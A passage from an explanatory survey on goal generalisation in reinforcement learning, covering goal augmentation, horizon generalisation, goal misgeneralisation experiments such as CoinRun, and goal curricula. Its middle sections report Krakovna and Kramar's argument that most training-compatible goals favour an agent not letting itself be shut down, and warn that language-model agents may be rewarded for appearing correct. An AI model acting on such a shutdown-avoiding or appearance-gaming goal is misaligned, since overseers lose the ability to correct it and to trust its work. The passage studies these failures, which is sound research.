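To test the method, the team recorded new data in six simulated mazes, three with a rolling ball and three with a four-legged robot. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, which overlapped slightly with others, and each test pair had its start and goal in different regions. The team did not use the existing datasets for these mazes because most of the test pairs already appeared in them. Goal augmentation improved both imitation methods in five of the six mazes. Across all experiments, it raised performance by up to a factor of 2.5. Without augmentation, ten times more data barely helped Decision Transformer on new pairs, and adding layers had no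 effect.

### Imagining goals with a geometric horizon model

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a learned model of future states. Its method, TD-Aug, trains a geometric horizon model, which takes a state and an action and generates a state that the agent might reach later, without simulating the steps in between.

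The model is "geometric" because the number of steps ahead is random and follows a geometric distribution. The future state is one step ahead with probability 1 − γ, two steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If M(·|s,a) is the distribution of future states under the mixture policy, then

M(·|s,a) = (1 − γ) · P(·|s,a) + γ · E[M(·|s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the mixture policy's action there. The model learns from this equation in the same way that value learning uses the Bellman equation. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the next state. Otherwise, it is the model's own prediction from the next state onwards.

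In the three rooms, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stays in C once it arrives. When the agent moves up from A, the model generates B as the future state with probability 0.1. Otherwise it uses its prediction for B, which is C. The model therefore generates C with probability 0.9, although no recording contains both A and C.

TD-Aug then trains a policy by imitation. For each recorded move, it takes the goal from the model half the time and from later in the same recording the other half. In the example, the move up from A would have goal C in 45% of cases and goal B in 55%.

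Predicting far ahead is difficult because little of the training target is real data. With γ = 0.998, which corresponds to an average of 500 steps, the recorded next state has a weight of only 0.2%. TD-Aug also uses recorded states from further ahead, about 100 steps on average, and uses the model's predictions only beyond them. This raises the weight on recorded states to about 20%, but it introduces some bias because each recording reflects one policy's behaviour instead of the mixture's.

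A theorem in the paper connects the method to value learning. If all goals came from a perfect model, training would be equivalent to imitation weighted by the mixture policy's values. The trained policy would favour actions that make the goal more likely under the recorded behaviour, but this is only one round of improvement, so it does not guarantee the best route.

The main test used ball mazes from the OGBench benchmark. Each training recording covered at most four maze cells, while test trips could span the whole maze. The table shows success rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs. In the teleport maze, some locations send the ball to a random exit.

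| Method | Medium | Large | Giant | Teleport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with relabelled goals | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| + goals from a model trained only on recorded futures | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| + goals from a model that predicts one step at a time | 94 | 51 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| + goals from TD-Aug | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| QRL, a value-learning method | 88 | 89 | 54 | 2 | 58 |

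The model in the second row is a control. It also generates new goals but does not learn to connect recordings, and it helped little. The clustering method averaged 50%. These results support the explanation that imitation had been missing connections between recordings, not just more goals.

TD-Aug also raised average success from 29% to 56% in two robot mazes with camera images, but HIQL, an existing method that uses intermediate subgoals, reached 69%. In three object-manipulation tasks, each recording showed one step, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, but the tests required several. TD-Aug raised average success on these tasks from 13% to 52%. Imitation without augmentation reached 44% when it trained on longer recordings, so the added goals more than made up for the short recordings in these tasks.

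### Is value learning necessary?

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found that Monte Carlo methods can sometimes stitch recordings together, even though they use only what actually happened later in the same trajectory. Stitching therefore does not always require temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which predictions for one state depend on predictions for the next, although the first two rows of the table suggest that it does.

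They point out that trajectories in realistic environments rarely pass through exactly the same state. Information can spread between trajectories only if the value function gives similar values to similar states. A neural network may do this with either form of learning.

The team trained agents to move boxes on a grid and tested them in two ways. For the first test, agents trained on moving all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. They could do this by combining two familiar moves. For the second, some boxes were already in place during training, but the agents had to move all of them at test time.

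In the second test, Monte Carlo methods had small gaps between training and test performance, often comparable to those of TD methods. TD methods were slightly better overall, but the size of the network that estimated values mattered more than the choice of method. In contrast, making Decision Transformer larger did not help. The two studies are not directly comparable, though, because Decision Transformer imitated fixed recordings, while the grid agents learned values from experience they collected themselves.

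The diagonal test became much harder as the number of boxes grew, and even TD methods could fail. An agent might leave some boxes in the intermediate quarter while carrying another to the final quarter. No training task required boxes in both places, so this arrangement might never have occurred in training, even though the start and goal were both familiar.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

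Long trips are a special case of new start-goal pairs, since a policy trained only on short trips has never seen a distant start and goal together. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when success on short trips carries over to long ones. By their strict definition, a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs less than some distance c apart implies that it is optimal for all pairs.

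They connect this to planning invariance. A planner can divide a long trip by choosing a waypoint w on the way from s to g. A policy is planning-invariant if it acts the same whether it receives the waypoint or the final goal:

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

Suppose a corridor policy is optimal for every pair of cells up to two apart. A user asks it to go from 0 to +4, and the planner chooses +2 as the waypoint. The policy moves right for goal +2, so if it is planning-invariant, it also moves right for goal +4. Once it reaches +2, the final goal is only two cells away, a distance it can already handle. The policy can therefore make trips of four cells and, by the same argument, eight cells and then the whole corridor.

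One way to obtain planning invariance is to choose actions using a quasimetric, a distance function that satisfies the triangle inequality:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

In a quasimetric, unlike in an ordinary distance, the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. This is useful if the agent can jump down from a ledge but has to walk a long way round to get back up. Some neural networks are built so that their outputs always satisfy the triangle inequality. The policy takes the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance to the goal.

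Myers and colleagues prove that a planning-invariant policy is optimal for all pairs of start and goal if it is optimal for all nearby pairs. This condition on nearby pairs must hold from every state. Their main proof is for predictable transitions, and they extend it to random ones. Planning invariance is not enough without the condition, because a policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant but cannot reliably reach even nearby goals.

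The theorem also defines "nearby" using the policy's distance function. This matters when the function is learned, because the triangle inequality prevents it from overestimating long distances relative to short ones, but not from underestimating them. For example, a function that treats the corridor as a ring, with −5 next to +5, satisfies the triangle inequality and is correct for every pair up to five cells apart. But from −5 with goal +5, the policy would push left against the wall, because the function gives a distance of 1 from −5 and 2 from −4. Training only on short trips would not reveal this error.

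### How far the generalisation extends

Real policies succeed less often as the distance to the goal grows. Myers and colleagues summarise this decline with η, the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. If a policy always succeeds at distance c, then η = 0.8 gives success rates of 80% at 2c, 64% at 4c and 51% at 8c. With η = 0.5, the rates are 50%, 25% and 12.5%.

They also define a policy's reach as the sum of its success rates over all distances, in units of c. For η below 0.5, the worst-case reach is 1 + η/(1 − 2η), which is only 1.125 when η is 0.1. The reach becomes infinite at η = 0.5, but the success rate still falls towards zero as distance grows, so infinite reach does not mean reliable performance at long distances.

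The first experiment used a small maze and 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps. Only 14% of the possible pairs of start and goal appeared together in any trajectory. A policy that used the average recorded travel times became less successful as distances grew. The team then repeatedly replaced each estimated distance with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint, until the estimates satisfied the triangle inequality. A policy using these distances generalised almost perfectly to distant goals. The procedure is close to an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, so the experiment mainly confirms that the principle works when a table can store every distance.

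Neural networks gave weaker results in the same maze. Methods that measured straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for CMD-1, which uses a quasimetric network. Methods that gained less from a separate planner also tended to generalise better to distant goals, as the theory predicts.

In a harder experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away and was tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the form of the distance function affected how well success carried over to longer distances, but no method generalised perfectly. In two further environments, a winding maze and a simulated humanoid, CMD-1 retained more of its success at longer distances than a method without a quasimetric network did.

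Planning invariance can also come from how a policy represents goals. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues train an imitation policy to represent a distant goal similarly to the waypoints that lead to it. Their method, BYOL-γ, predicts the representations of states at random distances ahead. It had the best average performance of the methods they compared on OGBench, and it needs neither generated goals nor value learning.

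### Distant goals and unfamiliar places

A distant goal can still be a state that appeared in training. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude completely unseen states from their theory, because their argument depends on a chain of short trips that the policy can already make.

Suppose the agent trains on short trips between all the cells from 0 to +5. Horizon generalisation would allow it to go from 0 to +5 even if no training trip was longer than two cells. It would not guarantee that the agent could go from 0 to −3, although −3 is closer. No training trip includes a step into −3, so short trips cannot be chained together to reach it. Reaching −3 would require something else, such as describing the goal by its displacement from the agent.

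The same limit applies to added goals. Clustering selects goals that already appear in the recordings, and a perfect geometric horizon model would generate only states that the mixture policy can reach. If every recording stayed in the right half of the corridor, neither method would supply correct training examples for the left half. A test of new destinations must therefore exclude all visits to them from the training data, not just the trajectories that connect them to the test starts.

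## Policies that pursue a different goal

In most of the failures described so far, the policy could not reach the new goal, and instead pushed against a wall or missed an unfamiliar target. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish such capability failures from goal misgeneralisation, where the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

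Both failures can occur in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues say that changing the image contrast can cause a capability failure, because it corrupts what the agent sees. When they moved the coin instead, the agent still got through the level but ran past the coin to the far end.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from specification gaming, in which a policy earns a high reward for behaviour the designer did not want because the reward is flawed. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent earned little of it once the coin had moved.

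### Goals that fit the training behaviour

The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's training actions are optimal. Krakovna and Kramar define this set in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* and give CoinRun as an example. For the original levels, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

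The definition barely constrains the rewards of states the agent did not visit in training. In a generalised MDP, these states include familiar cells paired with a new goal. Suppose the agent trains in the corridor only on goals +1 to +5. "Go to the cell the user names" and "go to the cell that distance to the right" then give identical rewards throughout training. If a user asks for −3, the second rule sends the agent to +3.

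Krakovna and Kramar use the set of compatible goals to study whether an agent would let itself be shut down. They consider a new state in which the agent can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any training state. Suppose that, if it carries on, the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, and that the discount factor is high enough for repeated visits to yield more reward than a single one. For any compatible reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those n states gives another compatible function, which favours carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour carrying on, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

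This is a statement about the number of goals, and it becomes a probability only if training picks a goal from the set at random, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. The experiments below suggest that this assumption poorly describes neural networks, which favour some features over others.

The set also leaves out some goals that a policy could learn, because real training rarely produces perfect behaviour. A policy can earn a high average return despite failing on a rare goal. It can also do so while pursuing a proxy goal, if the proxy and the intended goal rarely call for different actions in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that approximately maximising the average return can therefore produce a policy with the wrong goal.

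### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right end of each level, next to a wall, and reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, the team also calculated how often a policy would collect an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

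The team then trained more agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and randomising more reduced it further. In the 2% case, an agent that missed the coin in every randomised level would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, so even a small penalty for following the proxy changed what the agent learned.

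A similar change had less effect in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner brought them close to any cheese placed near it, whereas a coin placed at random in a level can be far from the end.

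In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the new situation. These conditions are common, but they don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy. The researchers expect the agent to learn it when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses simpler features or because, like picking up keys, it gives more frequent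 feedback.

### Testing for goal-directed behaviour

To define goal misgeneralisation formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. In one, the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule d that links observations to actions without pursuing anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

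p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) · η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities assigned to each goal and each device before seeing the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

The team checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible cells, and a device could respond only to the type of cell in front of it. They wrote rules to generate the trajectories instead of training a network. One rule walked directly to where the goal had been in training. Another moved at random until it crossed a memorised path. Both did badly when the task changed, but the test gave the first a 99.99% probability of being an agent and the second only 6.7%.

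This calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and its result depends on which goals and devices the researcher includes. For example, a device that could observe its exact position could also walk directly to the old goal.

An unpublished master's thesis gives a version for policies that receive a task as input. It separates the distribution of training tasks, p_train(c), from the distribution of test tasks, p_test(c). Write M(c) for a measure of success at task c. The policy misgeneralises if, when it receives some test task c₁, it does better at another task c₂:

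E[M(c₂) | task c₁] > E[M(c₁) | task c₁]

This version fits a generalised MDP well because it compares the goal the policy received with the goal it achieved. However, the inequality can also hold for an incompetent policy. For example, a corridor agent that wanders at random for a few moves will visit +1 more often than +5, whichever goal it receives. The thesis therefore also requires the policy to have succeeded at c₁ in training and to pursue c₂ capably.

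### Why stating the goal may not be enough

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, but it can still pursue a different goal, because it learns to use that input only if doing so increases reward during training.

If the CoinRun agent had received the instruction "get the coin" in every training level, it could have ignored the instruction without losing reward, because the instruction would never have changed. Giving the agent the coin's coordinates would not have helped much either, since the coin was always at the end of the level. The goal input starts to matter when two episodes look the same but have different goals that require different actions. For example, the designer could place the coin in the middle of the level and ask for the coin in half of the episodes and for the end of the level in the other half.

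In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers tentatively attribute this to implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. If they are right, the environment can influence an agent's goal without the user intending it or knowing about it. They were still trying to find out which features lead to which goals.

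### Colour or shape

When several goals are compatible with the training data, minor details of training can affect which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, a total that leaves out trials where the red line blocked the way.

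This looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the behaviour in a simpler environment and found that changing the random seed, which sets the random numbers used in training, such as the network's starting weights, could reverse it. The researchers traced the difference to which colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its target. A screen makes yellow from red and green, so an agent could learn to detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that used only the green channel would not detect a red line, so it would go to the yellow gem regardless of its shape.

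The study also found that about 1 in 500 agents were outliers in how they learned to solve the task. A result from a single training run may therefore not be typical of the training method.

### Training on one goal and then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether a developer can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history. They trained agents in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step incurred a penalty of 0.1. The agent saw only an image of the maze and was not told its goal.

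Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that did not affect the reward.

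To test the agents, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Many of these tests have no correct answer. If an agent has trained on red crosses, the training reward does not determine whether it should go to a blue cross or a red ring. Brown and Young therefore use the broader term "goal generalisation" for how agents behave in such cases.

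The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two scores determines the probability of each outcome. This system assumes that odds multiply, so an agent that chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, should choose A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The training reward did not require this consistency, because it never required the agents to choose between such objects.

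The scores showed several patterns:

- **Some features mattered more than others.** Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. After training on red crosses, an agent strongly preferred crosses to red objects. After training on red diamonds, it strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.
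- **Early goals persisted.** An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds.
- **Shared features interfered with new ones.** If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, but the agent learned a much weaker preference for the new shape than it would have otherwise.
- **Order mattered when the goals shared a feature.** The preference for crosses was often much weaker if crosses came second. Without a shared feature, order had little effect.

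The preference for shape is the opposite of the preference for yellow that Langosco and colleagues observed, although both teams used the same training algorithm and general type of network. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so a different seed might have changed any agent's behaviour. They argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this. Their argument is a good reason to trust the averages across agents, but not the case studies of individual agents.

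### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that they call latent policy gradients. It gives each of the ten colours and shapes a value, and an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the maze contains only that object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

e^v/(1 + e^v)

With two objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a is e^(v_a)/(e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 in the denominator represents reaching neither.

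The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting the values so that the agent reaches its goal more often. A second term in the training objective stops the probability of reaching the goal from approaching 100%. Training therefore pushes the goal's value towards a fixed target, about 1.43 in the fitted model, at which the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

How the increase is divided between colour and shape depends on the salience of each feature, written k below. If features do not affect each other, then

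increase in a feature's value = (target − current value of the goal) × k/(sum of k over the goal's two features)

The fitted saliences are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. Taking the target as 1 and starting from 0, full training would give these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
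| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

This simplified calculation reproduces the patterns in the experiment. An agent that has trained on red diamonds already values red at 0.56, so a red cross starts more than halfway to the target. Only 0.44 remains to be learned, and part of that goes to red again, so the cross ends up with 0.29 instead of 0.66. The value of diamonds stays at 0.44 because the second stage contains no diamonds.

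The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. For example, training on crosses lowers the value of rings. The model has 57 parameters, shared across all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young chose the model's parameters to make the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed frequencies.

The table compares the model with simpler versions. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. For the first column, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the training sequences and tested it on the rest. For the second, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

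| Prediction method | Error on withheld sequences | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage made the predictions much worse, so a developer who knows only an agent's most recent goal is missing useful information. Ignoring the order made little difference on average, even though order matters for some pairs of goals. The second column is the stronger evidence for the model, because there the model predicted the effect of a second stage without data from any two-stage agents.

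When the agent clearly preferred one object in a pair, the full model identified that object 87.7% of the time. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young measured only the choice between the two objects and left out the chance of reaching neither. They calculated both figures on the data they had used to fit the model, but overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy because the error on withheld training sequences was almost the same as the error on all the data.

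The full model could still be improved. Its error is 0.151 on this data, and giving every agent its own score for every object reduces the error to 0.092. But those scores require observing each agent's choices, while the model needs only the agent's training history.

The study covers one training algorithm, one type of network, and at most two stages of training in small mazes. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals that depend on the relation between objects, such as "put the mug beside the kettle".

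### Language models

Developers also train language models in stages, first to predict text and then with several kinds of feedback. Brown and Young give this as a motivation for their work, but their results in mazes do not show that language models form preferences the same way.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen without reinforcement learning. The blog post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes Gopher, a language model that learned from a few examples how to evaluate expressions and then asked redundant questions.

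The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback may reward language-model agents for appearing correct instead of succeeding at the task. Because these agents carry out long tasks, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone notices. The survey also considers process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where steps can be checked one at a time. It does not show that they can detect an agent that takes sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

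Feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness is flawed, so its direct effect counts as specification gaming under Shah and colleagues' distinction. An investigator couldn't identify goal misgeneralisation in a deployed agent from its behaviour in use alone, and would also need to know what the training tasks were and what the feedback rewarded. The CoinRun example is so clear because the researchers knew the training levels, the reward and the test levels.

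### Does a "different goal" explain anything?

One could object that "the policy pursues a different goal" is just another way of saying that its return is low. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward function, such as one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. By that standard, even an agent stuck against a wall would count as successfully pursuing a goal, that of being stuck.

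A claim about an agent's goal is informative if it predicts behaviour in situations that the researcher did not use to infer the goal. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both explained why the agent ran past the coin. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but this agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. A low return would not have predicted this. Similarly, the scores that Brown and Young fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the agents' choices in other pairs.

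The distinction also affects what a developer should do. The CoinRun agent needed training on levels where the coin and the end were in different places. More training on the original levels would not have helped, because the agent could already run, jump and avoid enemies. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

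Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to tell whether a policy has a goal. If a policy always moves right in a corridor, the goal "reach +5" and the rule "always move right" predict the same action in every cell.

In other cases, no single goal fits the whole system. The CoinRun agents learned both a policy and a value function. The value function gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change those estimates. Yet the policy moved the agents through the wall, away from the states with the highest estimates. The agents that Dorn and colleagues studied pursued a mixture of goals. For systems like these, describing what the policy does in each kind of situation is more accurate than naming one goal.

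## Choosing the goals to train on

Developers can choose which goals to train a policy on, and the most useful training goals often differ from those that users will request most. The behavioural goals, which the policy attempts in training, can therefore differ from the desired goals, which it will have to serve in deployment.

Deliberately training on different goals from those expected in deployment can help in two situations. First, an untrained policy earns no reward on hard goals, so practising them early wastes time. Goal curricula reduce this waste. Second, when a goal is rare in training, failing at it barely lowers the average return, so the policy may not learn it. Training for low regret corrects this.

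How often a goal appears does not change the best actions for it, so the mismatch affects only the order in which the policy learns the goals and, if training is short, which goals it learns.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa and colleagues wanted a policy that succeeds on uniformly distributed test goals, but their curriculum favours training goals that the policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. They compared this early goal curriculum with SAGG-RIAC, an older method from developmental robotics that also explores a space of goals.

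Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take two thirds of the goals from a generator network and one third from a store of earlier goals, so that the policy does not forget them.
2. Train the policy on these goals.
3. Calculate the success rate for each goal and label the goal suitable if the rate is between 10% and 90%.
4. Train a second network to tell suitable goals from other goals, and train the generator to produce goals that the second network accepts.

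Suppose that corridor episodes last at most five moves and that an untrained policy moves at random. Its success rates are:

| Goal | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 69% | 38% | 22% | 6% | 3% |

The curriculum would begin with the six goals within three cells of the start. As the policy improves, its success rate should rise above 90% at goals ±1, which would then leave the curriculum, and above 10% at goals ±4, which would then enter it. This relies on the method's assumption that practice at one goal helps with its neighbours.

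In a maze with several branching paths, the average success rate of a simulated moving point rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth and 98% in the hundredth. A simulated four-legged robot also learned faster with the curriculum than with uniformly sampled goals, in open space and in a U-shaped maze. When trained on uniformly sampled goals with an added penalty for distance from the goal, the robot learned to stand still.

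Only about 20% of the generator's goals for the robot had the intended difficulty. Even so, the policy learned almost as fast as one that trained only on suitable goals, which the researchers found by a much more demanding search. The exact thresholds hardly mattered, since any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave basically the same result.

### Growing a curriculum from both ends

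A curriculum can also help when users want only one goal. Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to climb onto a box 0.7 metres high. The robot earned a reward only while it was at the goal on top. If it always started on the ground with this goal, it never got there, so it had no reward to learn from.

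The BVER method chooses both the starting states and the goals. In half of the training, the robot always attempts the real goal, at first from nearby states and gradually from farther away. In the other half, it starts from its normal position and attempts goals that are nearby at first and gradually farther away. A single goal-conditioned policy learns from both halves.

To extend either half, BVER repeats these steps:

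1. Pick a random point in the task space and find the nearest stored state.
2. Simulate random actions from that state and save some of the states they lead to.
3. Run the policy with the saved states as new starts or goals, and measure what fraction of the episode it spends at its goal.
4. Discard the states where this fraction is too low. Keep the rest for further exploration, and record which ones the policy has solved.

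Picking the stored state nearest to a random point pushes the search into unexplored space. Suppose the task space is a line from 0 to 100 and BVER has stored the states 0, 1, 2 and 3. A random point is closest to 3 with probability 97.5%, so almost all new exploration starts there. Half the time, BVER replaces the random point with a state that the other half of the curriculum has already solved, so the two halves grow toward each other. The idea comes from RRT-Connect, a path-planning algorithm that grows one search tree from the start and another from the destination until they meet.

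The table shows how many training iterations the policy needed to reach an average success rate of 75% over five training runs.

| Task | BVER | Only the goals move | Only the starts move |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-shaped maze | 800 | 1,100 | not reached |
| Moving a ring from one peg to another | 120 | not reached | not reached |
| Climbing onto a 0.7 m box | 3,800 | not reached | 3,800 |
| Climbing down from a 0.7 m box | 400 | 600 | 2,800 |

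On the box, the half that begins at the top does better, probably because a robot that moves at random falls off an edge more easily than it climbs one. A developer who uses both halves does not need to know in advance which one suits the task.

Training on auxiliary goals also prepared the policy for goals other than the target. The box-climbing policy still had a high success rate on goals drawn from the whole task space. A policy trained with an earlier curriculum, which changed only the starting states, was less robust to new goals, as one would expect since it had always trained on the same goal.

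In another test, the robot could reach its goal by climbing stairs, passing between pillars or going up a ramp. After ordinary training, it took the ramp in every successful episode, even when it started in front of the stairs. The BVER policy used the stairs in 64% of its successful episodes, the pillars in 21% and the ramp in 15%. This comparison used one training run per method.

BVER increased training time by about 28%. It also needs a simulator that can start from any state, and a task space in which distances are meaningful. So far, Pfammatter and colleagues have tested it only in simulation, with positions in two or three dimensions as goals. Moving the starts outwards also assumes that the robot can retrace its steps, but a robot that falls off a box may be unable to climb back up. Using a demonstration, if one is available, may be faster. Two methods that started episodes from points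 along a demonstration solved the 0.7-metre box in about 1,600 iterations, although the demonstration came from a policy trained with BVER.

### Why a rare goal can stay unlearned

Selecting goals by success rate can fail when the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. For the corridor policy that always moves right, the 10%–90% rule excludes the right-hand goals as too easy and the left-hand goals as too hard, so it selects no goal that would correct the policy. A success rate of 0% can mean that the policy cannot reach the goal or that it is pursuing a different one.

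Average return has a similar weakness. Suppose 99% of training goals lie on the right and 1% on the left, with the cells on each side equally likely. The policy that always moves right then loses only 0.01 × 0.819, or about 0.008, in expected return. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this policy. But for goal −1, the policy gets 0 and the best possible return is 1, so its regret is 1, the largest possible in the corridor.

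*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore compares two training objectives. Maximum expected value, the usual one, is the highest average return over a fixed training distribution. Minimax expected regret is the lowest regret that a policy can guarantee when an adversary chooses the distribution:

min over π of max over Λ of E over θ ~ Λ of [ V\*(θ) − V^π(θ) ]

Here θ is a level (the paper's term for a situation), Λ is a distribution over levels, and V\*(θ) is the best return any policy can obtain in θ. In the corridor, a level is a goal.

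The two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Expected return lost, with 1% of goals on the left | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Always move right | 0.008 | 1 |
| Pick a direction at random and keep going | 0.410 | 0.5 |

An adversary facing the policy that always moves right would choose goal −1 every time. Once the policy had learned to go left for −1, the adversary would choose any left-hand goal that the policy still missed, such as −2, where the regret is 0.9. If the policy overcorrected by always going left, the adversary would switch to +1. The adversary would run out of useful goals only when the policy responded correctly to all of them.

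### What the two theorems prove

The formal analysis compares the true goal with a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on it can never discourage a policy from pursuing the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy earns a return under the true goal that is more than C below the maximum.

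With the corridor proxy "go to the cell that distance to the right", the right-hand goals are non-distinguishing. The left-hand goals are C-distinguishing for C = 0.65, because the best return on each is at least 0.6561 and a policy that keeps moving right gets 0 on all of them.

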